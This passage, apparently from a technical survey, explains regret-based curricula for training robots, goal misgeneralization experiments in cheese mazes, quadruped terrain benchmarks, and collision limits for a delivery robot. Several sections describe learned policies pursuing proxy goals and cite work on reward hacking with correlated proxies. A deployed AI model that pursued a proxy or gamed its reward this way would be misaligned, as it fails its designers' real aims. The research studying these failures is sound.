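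The simulator must also be able to restart from any physical state. In the racing test, the second simulator was a perfect copy and the program had data on which of the tiles the car had crossed were icy, so the belief model was exact. Training took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods. If several hidden quantities interacted, such as friction, parcel weight and tire wear, the engineer would probably have to train an approximate belief model, and its errors would carry over into the robot's training.

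SAMPLR's correction assumes that the teacher sometimes offers every level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret-maximizing teacher may instead offer only levels with irreducible regret. In that case, SAMPLR can correct how the robot responds to hidden water, but it can't teach the robot to take a bend that never appears in training.

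## Rare hazards and policies that learn the wrong goal

A robot can also ignore a hazard it can detect, because the hazard seldom affected its return in training. Suppose the delivery robot's camera can now detect water, and nearly every training corridor has a yellow warning sign beside the wet patch. Slowing down for signs then earns almost the same return as slowing down for water. A robot that learns to slow down for signs will slow down for every marked puddle but hit an unmarked one at full speed.

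This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The policy keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a *proxy goal*, a reward function that rewarded nearly the same behavior as the true one during training. This can happen even when the engineer programmed the right reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask whether a regret-based teacher prevents it.

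### Distinguishing levels

Write U(π, θ) for the expected return under the true goal, as before, and Ũ(π, θ) for the expected return under the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one:

argmax_π Ũ(π, θ) ⊆ argmax_π U(π, θ)

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return.

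A corridor is non-distinguishing if a sign stands beside the water and distinguishing if the water is unmarked, because the robot can then obey the signs perfectly and still skid, which loses it 25 points in the delivery table. A sign left on a dry floor also makes a level distinguishing, but the robot loses only 3 points there, for slowing down unnecessarily.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the shift from training to deployment with two numbers. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. The dangerous case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

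### The two theorems

The first theorem is about training for the highest average return on a fixed distribution, as domain randomization does. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so the theorem considers every policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in use, and its true return there satisfies

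U(π, use) < max_π′ U(π′, use) − βC

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

Suppose 1% of the training corridors have unmarked water. A robot that follows the signs earns 1 in 99% of corridors and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. A second robot slows down for all water but drives a little clumsily, and earns 0.985 everywhere. Training for the average return favors the first robot. If 80% of the corridors in the real building have unmarked water, the first robot's average falls to 0.2 while the second still earns 0.985.

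If the best possible return is 1 on every level, the clumsy robot's largest regret is 0.015. The sign-follower's regret is 1 on levels with unmarked water and 0 on all others, so a regret-maximizing teacher would give it only levels with unmarked water until it learned to slow down.

The second theorem covers any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. For every mix of levels Λ, such a policy satisfies

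U(π, Λ) ≥ max_π′ U(π′, Λ) − ε

When the policy can observe which level it is in, the largest regret across levels can in principle be reduced to zero, because one policy could behave optimally on every level. The largest regret is therefore at most ε, and so is the average regret over any mix of levels. If the teacher finds only levels within δ of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ. For levels the robot can't tell apart, it weakens further, by the gap in irreducible regret described in the previous section.

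Neither α nor the proxy goal appears in this bound, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which shortcut the robot might learn. But the comparison between the theorems is a little unfair to averaging, because coming within ε of the best return on every level is much harder than coming within ε on average. Averaging also rules out a policy that loses more than C on every distinguishing level, once ε is no larger than αC. If α is 1% and C is 0.9, training would have to come within 0.009 of the best average return, or within 0.0009 if the hazard were ten times rarer. The first theorem therefore shows that a wrong goal can survive training, but not how often it does.

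### Three mazes with a misleading shortcut

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in mazes 13 tiles wide. The mouse could see the whole maze.

| Task | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
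| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Collecting keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based teachers, robust PLR and ACCEL. Each teacher ran with two regret estimates, both of which subtract the student's latest average return from a value for the best possible return. The first estimate uses the exact value, calculated by a program that solves the maze. The second, as in MaxMC, uses the highest return the student has ever earned on the level.

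Domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish, to teach agents the intended goal. With smaller shares, the agents kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. They still did well on the usual levels, but on the test levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys.

When 1% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing levels, both regret-based teachers produced agents that went to the cheese, with either estimate. ACCEL with the exact best return worked at every positive share tested in all three tasks, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. At that smallest share, ACCEL drew only about 16 distinguishing levels among about 1.6 million random ones in a run of 200 million training steps, if each batch contained one level for each of the 256 parallel simulations.

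Sixteen distinguishing levels were enough for ACCEL because it makes edited copies of levels. The edits moved the walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so a copy of a distinguishing level was nearly always distinguishing too. Robust PLR drew about twice as many random levels per run but could only replay the distinguishing ones it found, and it was less robust overall.

All methods trained for the same number of steps, although scoring the extra levels roughly doubled the running time. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization at a share of 0.001 gradually stopped producing misgeneralizing agents after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

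The researchers also changed the replay teachers to maximize failure. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes then made up about 80% of the buffer for most training shares, compared with about 18% of the usual random levels. The agents did poorly even on the usual levels.

### When the estimate misses the rare level

ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests when it used the estimated best return. The teacher, levels and learning algorithm were the same as in the successful runs, so this is direct evidence that a poor regret estimate can cancel the benefit of a regret-based teacher.

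Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that a student rarely earns a high return by chance when chests are scarce. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 2.9 and the student averages 1.5 because it keeps detouring for keys. If its best episode so far earned 1.7, the estimated regret is 0.2, but the true regret is 1.4. The teacher then skips the level and fills its buffer with copies of less useful ones. ACCEL's ability to copy levels helped a lot with exact regret, but it appears to have made results worse here.

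Unmarked water could cause the same problem as the wet patch past the blind corner. If the sign-follower skids on it every time, MaxMC and learnability both stay near zero. A second agent may not help, since *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PAIRED's antagonist also performs poorly at first on hard but feasible cases.

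Outside gridworlds, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports some success with estimating regret by comparing an agent with several reference policies. Its search method, MADRID, looked for high-regret positions in simulated football and found one in which a trained agent shot into its own goal. MADRID looked for weaknesses in an already trained agent, which is easier than steering the training of a new one.

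### Which goal the network learns first

The theorems don't predict which of two equally rewarding goals a network will learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the observation encoded the dish six times and the cheese once, to make the dish more prominent. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded both once, even domain randomization was somewhat robust when only a small share of training levels distinguished the two goals. Extra copies of the dish made domain randomization much more prone to the wrong goal, while the regret-based teachers did about as well as before. Similarly, a bright yellow sign is easier to detect than a faint sheen on linoleum.

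Two studies from 2026 extend this line of work, although neither uses a regret-based teacher. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch an object with a particular color and shape. Most agents trained in two stages, with a different object in each. The researchers then had every agent choose between pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color, and agents still favored features of their first object after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. This suggests that a robot that first learned to slow down for signs might keep slowing down for them on dry floors, even after it had learned to slow down for water.

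*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) tracked an agent in a similar cheese maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and later went straight to the cheese. The paper's theory predicts this progression from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. An engineer who stopped training in the middle stage would get a robot with the simpler goal of reaching the top-left region, even though the cheese was placed at random in about two-thirds of its training episodes.

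*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar problem on a real robot. A robot arm learned from human demonstrations to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or with a different motion if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background usually went with the horizontal pull. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations responsible, and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%. This was imitation learning and did not use regret, but the remedy resembles what a regret-based teacher does when it makes levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one more common.

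### What the teacher cannot supply

When the share of distinguishing levels was exactly zero, robust PLR and the standard version of ACCEL both failed because they had no such level to replay or copy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, a training process that may return any capable agent may return one that pursues the wrong goal. Adding more levels that don't distinguish the goals would not help. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) similarly argues that for robots trained on recorded data, more data reduces reliance on shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

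Edits can supply that variation if the engineer allows it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese to a random place, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and trained agents that went to the cheese, even when the random generator produced no such levels. In another version, edits put the cheese outside the corner as rarely as the random generator did. This version performed worse than the standard one because most edited copies of a distinguishing level had the cheese back in the corner.

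The researchers tested one agent from each setting in Cheese in the Corner on 122 cheese positions in a single maze. Some of the better, regret-trained agents still missed the cheese at particular positions.

The reward also has to be correct on the rare levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show why this is a strong assumption. They study programmed rewards that only roughly match the designer's real aims, and measure the match in the situations that a reference policy visits. This measurement gives no information about situations the reference policy never visits, where the real value of an action could be arbitrarily bad. A reward that an engineer has checked on dry corridors may be just as unreliable in a sideways skid. Liu and colleagues respond by training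 the policy against the worst reward consistent with the measured match.

Even with a correct reward, regret may not separate harm from delay. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that a shortfall from the optimum cannot distinguish suboptimal outcomes from harmful ones, and propose comparing performance with what would have happened without deploying the agent. In the delivery table, driving slowly on a dry floor has a regret of 3, and running into the blocked door has a regret of 5. These regrets are close, but the first robot earns 7 points and the second loses 5, while an undeployed robot would have earned 0.

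### Requirements for a hazard simulator

These experiments used small mazes with no physical danger, and there appears to be no replication yet on a simulated robot. What they imply for a hazard simulator is therefore an inference. For the delivery robot, the main requirements would probably be:

- **The simulator can separate each hazard from its usual cues.** It needs separate parameters for signs and water, so that it can produce unmarked puddles and signs on dry floors.
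- **The rare level is within reach of the search.** The W01-TEK quadruped runs described earlier last about 120 rounds of 256 levels, or at most 30,720 different levels. A hazard with a share of one in 100,000 would most likely never appear in such a run, and one with a share of one in 1,000 would appear about 31 times. For rarer hazards, the edits must be able to add the water directly.
- **Ignoring the hazard costs enough.** If a delivery earns 100 points and a skid costs only the 2 points for lost time, a robot can skid on every wet floor and stay within about 2% of the best return. Neither theorem rules out such a policy when ε is 0.02.
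- **The physics and the reward hold up in the rare case.** If a simulation error let the robot slide through a puddle faster than it could drive, the best return there would be too high. A regret-maximizing teacher would then keep offering that puddle until the robot learned to slide.
- **The regret estimate registers the hazard.** On a sample of hazard levels, the engineer could run a slow, careful controller written by hand. If it earns much more than the student on levels that the teacher scores near zero, the estimate is missing the hazard.

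## Tests on walking robots and other machines

A teacher that picks good levels for an agent in a maze may not pick good ones for a legged robot, which has to coordinate a dozen motors to avoid falling over. Gilewicz and colleagues tested this in simulation on five quadrupeds: the W01-TEK from Wrocław University of Science and Technology, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They compared fourteen teachers, which roboticists usually call *curricula*, and trained each robot five times with each curriculum, for a total of 350 runs.

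### Fourteen curricula on five quadrupeds

The curricula differed only in how they chose levels. Every student had the same network and learned with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For a given robot, every curriculum had the same number of simulated steps, not counting the antagonist's steps in the four PAIRED variants.

The trained students then faced four sets of levels. Three sets contain random terrain at quarter, half and full difficulty. Every feature scales with difficulty, so a 4 cm stair at full difficulty is 1 cm at quarter difficulty. The fourth set, the *held-out* terrain, contains regular structures that no training curriculum included, such as evenly spaced stairs and trenches. Its hardest levels have upward steps of 8 cm and trenches 20 cm wide, compared with at most 5 cm and 6 cm in training.

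For each robot and set of levels, Gilewicz and colleagues identify a *top group* of the curriculum with the best average and any others not significantly worse. A terrain curriculum from ordinary robotics practice is in 13 of the 20 top groups, and ACCEL is in 11. Neither robust PLR nor domain randomization over the full range is in any. Plain PAIRED is in only one, for quarter-difficulty levels on Spot, where all fourteen success rates are within 3.8 points of each other.

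These counts are only a rough guide. A curriculum can enter a top group because its results vary too much for the difference to be significant. On the W01-TEK, PAIRED with two-way copying averaged 70% at quarter difficulty and made the top group, while a simpler method that averaged 90% did not. The gap between 13 and 11 also means little, since the terrain curriculum and ACCEL have the same average rank across the five robots on quarter-difficulty levels, and ACCEL ranks slightly higher on held-out terrain.

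### The standard terrain curriculum

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues introduced the terrain curriculum in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Gilewicz and colleagues call it the de facto standard for legged robots. In their adaptation, each of 256 groups of 32 robots keeps one random terrain for the whole run. The terrain comes in eleven versions, from flat ground to full difficulty, and the curriculum works as follows:

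1. Each group starts on one of the six easiest versions.
2. The robots play one episode and the student learns from it.
3. If at least half of the robots succeed, the group moves up one version.
4. If the robots on average cover less than half the distance that their commands call for, the group moves down one version.
5. A group that passes the hardest version moves to a random one.

This rule does not estimate the best achievable return. It tends to keep each group near the hardest version that the student solves about half the time, which is where learnability is highest. An impossible staircase does little harm because the group drops back to a lower one. *Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Gurram, Uttam and Ohol, 2024), a review of the field, also credits the demotion rule with keeping the robot away from infeasible terrain.

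The rule requires a known way to make any level easier. An engineer can shrink a staircase, but how to make an easier version of a corridor where the warning sign is missing is less obvious. ACCEL doesn't require a way to make levels easier, but its random edits are slow to make the terrain harder here too. Its starting levels have bumps of at most 1 cm, and one edit changes their height by at most 1 cm, so reaching the maximum of 10 cm takes at least nine edits that increase the height. Each edit changes only two of the eight terrain parameters.

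### What the easy start explains

ACCEL draws its new levels at a tenth of full difficulty, while robust PLR draws them from the full range. The original experiments on the two-legged walker couldn't separate the effect of this easy start from the effect of editing, so Gilewicz and colleagues added two controls that don't depend on the student's performance. One draws every level at a tenth of full difficulty, and the other picks a random difficulty for each level.

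The table shows success rates in percent, first on quarter-difficulty random levels and then on held-out terrain. The learnability row shows results for a simplified form of SFL that uses the same replay buffer as robust PLR.

| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full range | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
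| Easy levels only | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
| Random difficulty | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 |
| Terrain curriculum | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |
| Robust PLR | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
| Replay by learnability | 86.3 / 55.9 | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 |
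| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 |

Comparing robust PLR with domain randomization over the full range is the cleanest test of regret-based selection, because both draw from the same levels. At a quarter difficulty, robust PLR did significantly better on the Go1 (45.9% against 34.9%) and on Barkour (33.5% against 20.9%), even though it trained on only about four-fifths of the steps it simulated. The two methods did not differ significantly on the other three robots. Making the levels easier raised the success rate much more, by 27 points on the Go1 and 39 on Barkour.

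On the Go1, starting on easy levels also helped at full difficulty. This matters because a quarter-difficulty test could favor students that trained on easy levels. Students that had trained only at a tenth of full difficulty solved 13.2% of the full-difficulty levels, compared with 3.9% for students that had trained only at full difficulty. ACCEL's students solved 16.0% and the terrain curriculum's solved 19.1%, the best result on that robot. A likely reason is that beginners fail so often on full-difficulty terrain that they have few successes to learn from. On the other three robots, no curriculum's students solved more than 5.0%.

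On the held-out terrain, ACCEL outperformed the easy-levels control on all five robots, by between 2 and 10 points, and the random-difficulty control on four. This suggests that ACCEL's advantage doesn't come only from starting with easy levels. It doesn't show that choosing levels by estimated regret caused the gain, because ACCEL also moves on to harder terrain and the easy-levels control never does. A control that began with easy levels and made them harder on a fixed schedule would help to separate the effect of regret from that of increasing difficulty, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

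On the Go1, the Go2 and Barkour, the curriculum that did best on quarter-difficulty levels did not do best on held-out terrain. On Barkour, replay by learnability solved about half as many quarter-difficulty levels as the terrain curriculum but had the highest success rate on held-out terrain.

### Different scores for the same edits

Three of the fourteen curricula generate and edit levels in the same way but differ in the score used to choose which levels to replay. ACCEL uses positive value loss. Another uses *learning progress*, the change in the average return on a level since the student's previous visit. The third trains an antagonist alongside the student and uses PAIRED's regret estimate. The table gives their success rates on held-out terrain.

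| Score | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 57.5% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 17.1% |
| Learning progress | 55.3% | 40.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 9.0% |
| PAIRED's estimate | 58.4% | 40.7% | 29.6% | 32.2% | 21.0% |

Positive value loss did better than learning progress on every robot, although the Go2 result is uncertain because the robot never learned to walk in some training runs. It also did better than PAIRED's estimate on three of the five robots, in about half the computing time. It was less effective in JaxNav, where it hardly distinguished useful levels from mastered ones. It may do better here because the value function gets a height map of the ground during training, which helps it predict how the robot will do on each terrain.

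The case for learnability only partly holds for these robots. When the buffer held unedited random levels, learnability gave a higher success rate on held-out terrain than positive value loss did on all five robots, but the difference was large only on Barkour and Spot. When a version of ACCEL that also enlarges features edited the levels, learnability did worse than positive value loss on four of the five.

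Chance may have misled PAIRED's teacher, since its regret estimate mistakes varying results for regret. Each agent has 32 copies on a level, and these copies get different speed and turning commands. If each copy succeeds with probability p and only success counts, the expected score for two identical agents is

1 − (1 − p)³² − p

which peaks at about 0.87 when p is around 0.11. Such a teacher would favor levels where both agents fail almost nine times in ten, even if neither has anything to learn from the other. The robots' actual rewards are more gradual, so this is only a possible contribution to PAIRED's weak results.

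### A robot that stops counts as failing

A robot succeeds in this benchmark if it never falls and finishes at least a set distance from its starting point. The distance is 1 metre multiplied by a factor for the robot's size, and most robots have six seconds to cover it. A robot that sensibly stopped at an impassable trench would therefore fail, just like one that fell in.

Slowing down can also count as failure. For the slowest command used in testing, the robot must cover 83% of the distance it would cover at the commanded speed, so a robot that walked a fifth slower throughout would fail even if it crossed every obstacle safely. A robot that does exactly as instructed can also fail, because some commands make it turn and end up close to where it started. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that a robot following its commands perfectly would reach the required distance on 62% of levels for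 Spot, 70% for the Go1 and Go2, and 95% for Barkour.

After easy training, the Go1 students succeeded 61.6% of the time on quarter-difficulty terrain and 69.3% of the time on flat ground, so the terrain probably didn't cause most of their failures.

The robots also had little opportunity to show caution. The walking policy can't see the terrain, so the robot can't slow down before a trench and can react only once it senses a foot drop. The policy's network has no built-in memory, which further limits what it can infer about the ground from earlier steps. Friction varies only at random during training on the W01-TEK, so no teacher can give the robot extra practice on slippery floors.

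### Medium difficulty and learning progress

Roboticists automated the choice of training terrain before regret-based methods were used on legged robots. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich. Their method measured how well the current policy could cross terrains with different settings. It then used particle filtering, a statistical method that keeps promising candidates and drops the others, to maintain a changing set of medium-difficulty terrains. As the robot improved, the selected terrains became harder.

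LP-ACRL, which Li, Li and Hutter introduced in 2026, chooses among a fixed set of terrain tasks by learning progress. According to Gilewicz and colleagues, it measures the change in average return between consecutive stages of training and is more likely to choose tasks with more progress. Unlike regret, learning progress can be computed without knowing the best achievable return. A task that the robot always solves or always fails shows no progress, so the method drops both mastered and impossible tasks without having to distinguish them.

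It would also neglect the wet patch past the blind corner as long as the delivery robot skids there every time. In the version that Gilewicz and colleagues combined with ACCEL, the score is negative when the return has fallen, so levels where the student is getting worse rank last and are removed first from a full buffer. If the robot's return on wet floors fell from 5 to −20 after a long spell of dry ones, this score would make wet floors less likely to come back.

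### TACL learns what the robot finds difficult

The methods so far change a list of terrain settings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, instead start from one large map and choose routes across it. The same platform can be easy to climb head-on and hard to climb at an angle, so their method, TACL, judges the difficulty of a route and not just of an obstacle:

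1. The current policy tries random routes, and the program records which sections it completes.
2. A network learns to predict the chance of failure on a section from the shape of the ground, the preceding section and the angle of the turn between them.
3. A search moves the waypoints of candidate routes until the predicted chance of failure is moderate.
4. The policy trains on those routes, and the cycle repeats.

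Choosing routes with a moderate chance of failure is close to choosing them by learnability. TACL's routes moved from flat ground to higher platforms as the policy improved. After training, the TACL policy completed 94.6% of 1,000 random routes, compared with 35.2% for a policy trained on random routes. The policy trained on random routes could climb reliably only to about 0.3 metres, and Liu and colleagues call it conservative. Its low limit is a form of overcaution, because the same kind of robot learned to climb twice as high when trained on suitable routes.

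TACL depends on the accuracy of its difficulty score. Before predicting difficulty, it compresses the description of the ground with another network. Without that step, the predictor's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.3%, and the trained robot completed only 47.4% of the routes. The search still found routes with the right predicted difficulty, but the predictions were wrong. Replay methods have the same weakness when their regret estimates are poor.

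The evidence that TACL is better than a hand-designed curriculum is mixed. At the end of training, TACL's policy completed 84.25% of the hardest routes over four kinds of obstacle, compared with 65.75% for the hand-designed curriculum's policy. But the latter had averaged 86.5% after only 5,000 of the 50,000 training rounds, so an engineer who saved that version would have had a slightly better result than TACL's final one. TACL also did worse on parkour courses, with a final success rate of 47% against 62%, because they require a specific maneuver that its search rarely found.

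TACL's advantage is clearer when the robot approaches obstacles from unfamiliar directions. On platforms no higher than those in training, its policy succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the hand-designed curriculum. That curriculum always used the same routes, so its robot had little practice approaching from other angles.

### FCTS builds terrain from failures

Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, use the robot's failures to decide what to build next. Their method repeats a cycle within a 24-hour search:

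1. The program picks one of the policies it has saved, favoring those that have led to good results and those it has rarely tried.
2. Robots using that policy attempt a fixed set of test terrains, 512 times each. The program finds where they most often stop, and records how the attempt ended and the shape of the ground there.
3. A language model writes three new terrains. One reproduces the failure, another varies the shape of the ground, and the last combines the two.
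4. The policy trains on an equal mix of the new terrain and terrain from earlier cycles.
5. The program trains further policies from the result, to estimate how much it could still improve.

FCTS uses failures to suggest what terrain to build, but it doesn't reward the language model for causing more of them. This distinguishes it from the failure-maximizing adversary, which fills training with impossible levels. The search favors terrain that leads to progress on the fixed tests, so it is unlikely to continue from a policy trained on impossible terrain. FCTS also drops terrain from later practice if training on it made the policy much worse. Like regret, these checks help keep impossible levels out of training, but FCTS doesn't estimate regret.

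Parameswaran and colleagues tested the policies on simulated copies of two real industrial and disaster sites not used in training. On one site, full of debris, FCTS had success rates of 84.0% on easy routes, 85.8% on medium, 44.7% on hard and 11.4% on very hard ones. The next best method had rates of 31.5%, 28.4%, 14.9% and 0.8%. The other site had exposed beams and large gaps. There, FCTS succeeded less often than another method on one route, 10.2% against 25.0%, but had the highest success rate on the other, 27.7% against 23.8% for the next best method.

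These figures depend on the engineer having already scanned the site. FCTS produces many policies, and Parameswaran and colleagues ran them on the simulated copy of the target site and kept the one that did best. They describe no similar selection for the rival methods, so some of FCTS's lead may come from having more policies to choose from. Choosing a policy this way could be reasonable for a delivery robot that works in one building, but it would help less with a hazard that wasn't there during the scan.

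### From simulation to hardware

Lee and colleagues prepare a walking policy for a real robot by modeling the motors realistically and varying physical properties at random during training. They also train in two stages, because direct training on rough terrain didn't succeed. First, a *privileged* policy learns with exact information about the ground and the robot's contact with it. A second policy then learns to imitate the first using only sensors that the real robot has. Roboticists often call these policies teacher and student too, but the privileged policy doesn't choose levels.

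Lee and colleagues report the most thorough hardware results here. Their controller sensed only the robot's joints and the motion of its body, and it was trained only on rigid simulated ground. The robot still walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. In a robotics competition, the controller drove two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure. The robot could also climb steps up to 13.4 cm high with a 10 kg load, which it had never carried in simulation.

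They also tested a hazard much like the wet floor, a moistened whiteboard. The robot soon lost its balance and fell when run by an earlier hand-designed controller, but with the learned one it adapted and kept walking in the commanded direction. The learned controller's network receives a history of recent sensor readings, so it can detect a slip and respond. In the same way, it learned to lift a foot higher after the foot caught on a step, although nobody had programmed this. In both cases the robot reacts after touching the hazard, which would be too late where the first contact does the damage.

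The robot averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss, 0.34 in mud and 0.25 in vegetation. These speeds alone don't show whether it slowed down out of caution or because the mud and branches held it back.

The newer methods have less evidence from hardware. Liu and colleagues ran a policy on a Unitree Go2 with a depth camera, and Parameswaran and colleagues had a Spot cross a pallet, climb over a block and walk down stairs. These demonstrations show that the policies can run on hardware, but neither paper's main text gives a success rate for the real robot.

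None of these hardware tests used a regret-based teacher, and the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues has no hardware results. Two-stage training would also cause a problem for a regret-based teacher. A privileged policy that receives the friction as input may have no regret on a patch of ice, so the teacher would stop choosing icy levels. But the policy deployed on the real robot can't sense the friction in advance and may still need practice on ice. An engineer would probably have to choose levels separately for the second stage.

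### Wheels, arms and language

The regret-based experiments on other machines described so far were all in simulation. They include JaxNav's wheeled robot, the racing car, and the simulated bodies on which Lanier and colleagues compared regret with their own method. Liu and colleagues mention VertiSelector, a 2025 method for wheeled robots on steep, uneven ground. It favors tasks with high prediction error, much like the original prioritized level replay.

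None of the regret-based experiments above involved driving in traffic, a robot arm, a drone or a robot that follows spoken instructions, so they don't show how well the approach would work in those cases. In FCTS and DiCode, the language model only supplies the levels and doesn't control the agent.

### Obstacles to wider use

Computing time is less of an obstacle for blind walking than one might expect from billion-step runs. A run in the quadruped benchmark took between 0.5 and 0.9 hours on one graphics processor, or nearly twice as long with PAIRED, and all 350 runs add up to roughly 300 hours. Computing exact regret would take much longer. The replay buffer holds 4,000 levels, and if finding the best return on each took as long as one training run on the Go1, scoring the buffer once would take about 2,800 hours. FCTS also needs a lot of computing time because each new policy requires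 a complete training run. With several runs in parallel, it finished 25 cycles in 24 hours, compared with about five when running one at a time.

A more serious limit for a robot that works around people is that the quadruped benchmark, TACL and FCTS all concentrate on terrain. Their levels don't include a child stepping out of a doorway or a glass vase beside the path. Adding these would require new shapes in the simulator, a believable model of how the child moves, and a penalty for hitting the child or the vase.

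Simulator errors can also affect which levels a teacher picks. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2020 that simulators were severely limited in how they represent slipping, soft contact and crumbling ground. Their controller still coped with such ground, but it was trained with a teacher that selected terrain of medium difficulty. A regret-maximizing teacher would be more exposed to simulator errors, as in the earlier example of the puddle that the delivery robot learns to slide through.

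Gilewicz and colleagues had to correct one such error before they began. The existing software for some of the robots checked for a fall by measuring the body's height above a fixed zero level. A robot in a deep enough pit would therefore count as fallen whatever it did, so every policy would earn the same low return and a regret-based teacher would not select the pit. On a high platform, a robot lying on its belly could count as standing. Gilewicz and colleagues now measure height from the ground beneath the robot. An engineer who adds water, doors and people to a simulator will have many more such rules to check.

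## Choosing scenarios by predicted harm

Even with an accurate simulator and exact regret, training can produce a robot that often bumps into people, because regret reflects only what the reward counts. Suppose the delivery robot earns 100 points per parcel and loses 1 point per second and 5 points per collision. In a busy corridor, driving fast takes 20 seconds and causes a collision on 26% of trips. Driving slowly takes 30 seconds and causes one on 1% of trips. The expected returns are

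fast: 100 − 20 − 0.26 × 5 = 78.7

slow: 100 − 30 − 0.01 × 5 = 69.95

If these are the only two ways to drive, the fast robot has zero regret, although it hits somebody on about one trip in four. The slow robot has a regret of 8.75, so a regret-maximizing teacher would keep giving it busy corridors until it learned to drive fast.

### A larger penalty or a separate limit

The simplest remedy is a larger penalty. The two speeds score equally when the collision penalty is 40 points, and above that the robot drives slowly. But the right penalty differs between corridors. In a quiet corridor where fast driving causes a collision on 2.6% of trips and slow driving on 0.1%, the speeds score equally only at 400 points. With a penalty above 400, the robot drives slowly in both corridors, but it also does not cross a crowded lobby where even slow driving causes a collision on 20% of trips. The engineer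 may or may not want that, and a penalty gives her no direct way to specify how many collisions are acceptable.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* does. It records a separate *safety cost*, such as 1 per collision, and looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected cost C within a limit d:

max over policies π of U(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

With a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, the robot can drive fast on 16% of its trips through the busy corridor, since 0.16 × 0.26 + 0.84 × 0.01 = 0.05.

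A common way to train such a policy is to let the program adjust the penalty. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, trained their agents like this. The penalty is a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, and the policy maximizes

U(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

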